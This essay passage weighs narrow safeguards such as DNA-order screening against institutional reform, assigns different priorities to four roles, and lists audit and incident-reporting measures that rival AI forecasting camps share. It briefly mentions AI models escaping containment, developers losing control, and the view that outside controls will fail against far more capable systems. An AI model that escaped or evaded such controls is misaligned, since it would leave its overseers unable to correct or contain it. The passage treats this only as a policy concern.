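Someone who cares most about pandemics or loss of control may still want to protect institutions first. If an engineered virus began to spread, health agencies would have to detect it, governments would have to buy vaccines, and people would have to believe official advice. If an AI company concealed a dangerous incident, a regulator would have to investigate and a court would have to enforce the penalty. Damage to these institutions makes many other dangers worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the harm AI already does to society as a whole could magnify other existential risks.

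A 2022 study by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and found lower COVID-19 infection rates where people had more trust in their government and in one another. Countries' scores for pandemic preparedness did not predict infection rates in the same way. Countries with more trust may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, but the result suggests that plans and laboratories achieve less when people don't cooperate.

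The usual reply is that a narrow safeguard may buy more safety for the same money. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders by comparing them with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Suppose $10 million spent on better public administration would reduce the harm from five dangers by 0.1 percent. If their combined expected toll is 500,000 lives, this would save 500. The same sum spent on screening might reduce the harm from a single danger by 2 percent, which would save 2,000 lives if that danger's expected toll is 100,000. Better administration would save more lives only if it reduced the harm from the five dangers by more than 0.4 percent. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the effect of screening is easier to estimate because testers can order dangerous sequences and count how many companies fill the orders.

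Screening needs institutions too. A company that turns customers away loses business to rivals that don't, so a government may have to require screening and inspect the companies. That calls for one competent inspectorate, but hiring clerks for housing disputes would do nothing to stop a virus. "Institutions" is therefore too broad a category to put first. The argument for putting them first works best for the particular bodies that would have to deal with a given danger, such as the Australian agency that checked its inbox for security warnings only once a day.

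Priorities also depend on how soon someone expects the danger. A government can pay for better screening within a year, but a public that has stopped believing its health agency may take a decade to trust it again. Someone who expects the danger soon will prefer the screening, while someone who expects it in 20 years has more reason to start by rebuilding trust.

Governments could learn more from rehearsals, such as a simulated outbreak. If officials had the right tools but no agency had the authority to use them, institutional reform should come first. If a competent agency failed because it could not trace a DNA order, the narrow safeguard should come first.

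### Four people with the same beliefs

A court administrator, a legislator, the head of safety at an AI laboratory and the director of a charitable foundation should work on different problems now, even if they all believe that an engineered pandemic is a far greater danger than slow courts and that loss of control may be greater still.

The court administrator should work on the backlog. By law, she must spend her budget on the courts, and people who file cases are entitled to a decision. She can simplify a form or move staff to urgent applications, but she can do almost nothing about viruses.

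Only the legislator in the group can make companies do things they would rather not do, so he should give much of his time to rules that work only if everyone has to follow them, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders. He also has to vote on the courts' budget, because the administrator can't create new judgeships herself. And he answers to voters, who may care more about their jobs than about either danger.

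The head of safety at an AI laboratory can see what a model does before anyone outside the company can, and can have it switched off. So she should put containing and testing the company's own models first, even if she thinks a pandemic is more likely than a model escaping. If the company sells software that ranks applications for benefits, she is also responsible for checking whether it treats some claimants unfairly.

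The foundation's director has no authority over anyone but can choose almost any cause, so he should look for useful work that others have left undone. If governments already spend heavily on DNA screening, his next grant might do more good by paying for research on how courts cope with AI-written claims, even though he considers court delays the smallest of the dangers.

People may also talk publicly about dangers other than the one they fear most. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting action. An organisation that worries mainly about extinction might therefore campaign about jobs, but it would risk winning support for retraining schemes and not for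 controls on dangerous models.

Dividing the work like this fails when everyone assumes that someone else is handling a problem. OpenAI, for instance, knew about the Medicare breach for weeks before it told the Australian government. Someone needed to be responsible for passing on the warning, and neither OpenAI's priorities nor the government's explain the delay.

### Measures that several camps support

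People who disagree about which danger is greatest can still want the same information. In their joint article for Asterisk, the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* authors call for developers to disclose their safety measures and for independent auditors to test models during and after training. They support stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside safety researchers. They want the public to learn about safety incidents quickly and governments to employ people who understand the technology. They also agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons.

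These measures are useful under either forecast. If AI is about to improve itself, incident reports may give the first warning that developers are losing control. If it spreads slowly, hospitals and banks can use the same reports to learn which products fail. The groups still disagree about how much such measures can achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor think that outside controls will remain effective, while *AI 2027* predicts that they will fail against systems far more capable than people unless developers have solved alignment.

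Researchers who study existing harms want much of this too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety and found that both fields work on audits, transparency and weak governance. Ethics researchers have developed standard documents that describe a model and the data behind it, and safety researchers have developed safety cases, which set out the argument and evidence that a system is safe to use. But the two fields rarely learn from each other. With the help of a language model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh judged that 95.4 percent of the papers neither seriously engaged with the other field nor brought the two together. Only 59 papers did both.

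Two thirds of the AI researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that people who create AI systems should be accountable for those systems' effects. Some companies also accept a duty to report incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Australia.

The camps would find it harder to agree on what an auditor should look for. A model could pass an audit that covers only weapons, hacking and loss of control, yet still underestimate how sick Black patients are. Checking for every danger takes longer and costs more, and METR had only ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5.
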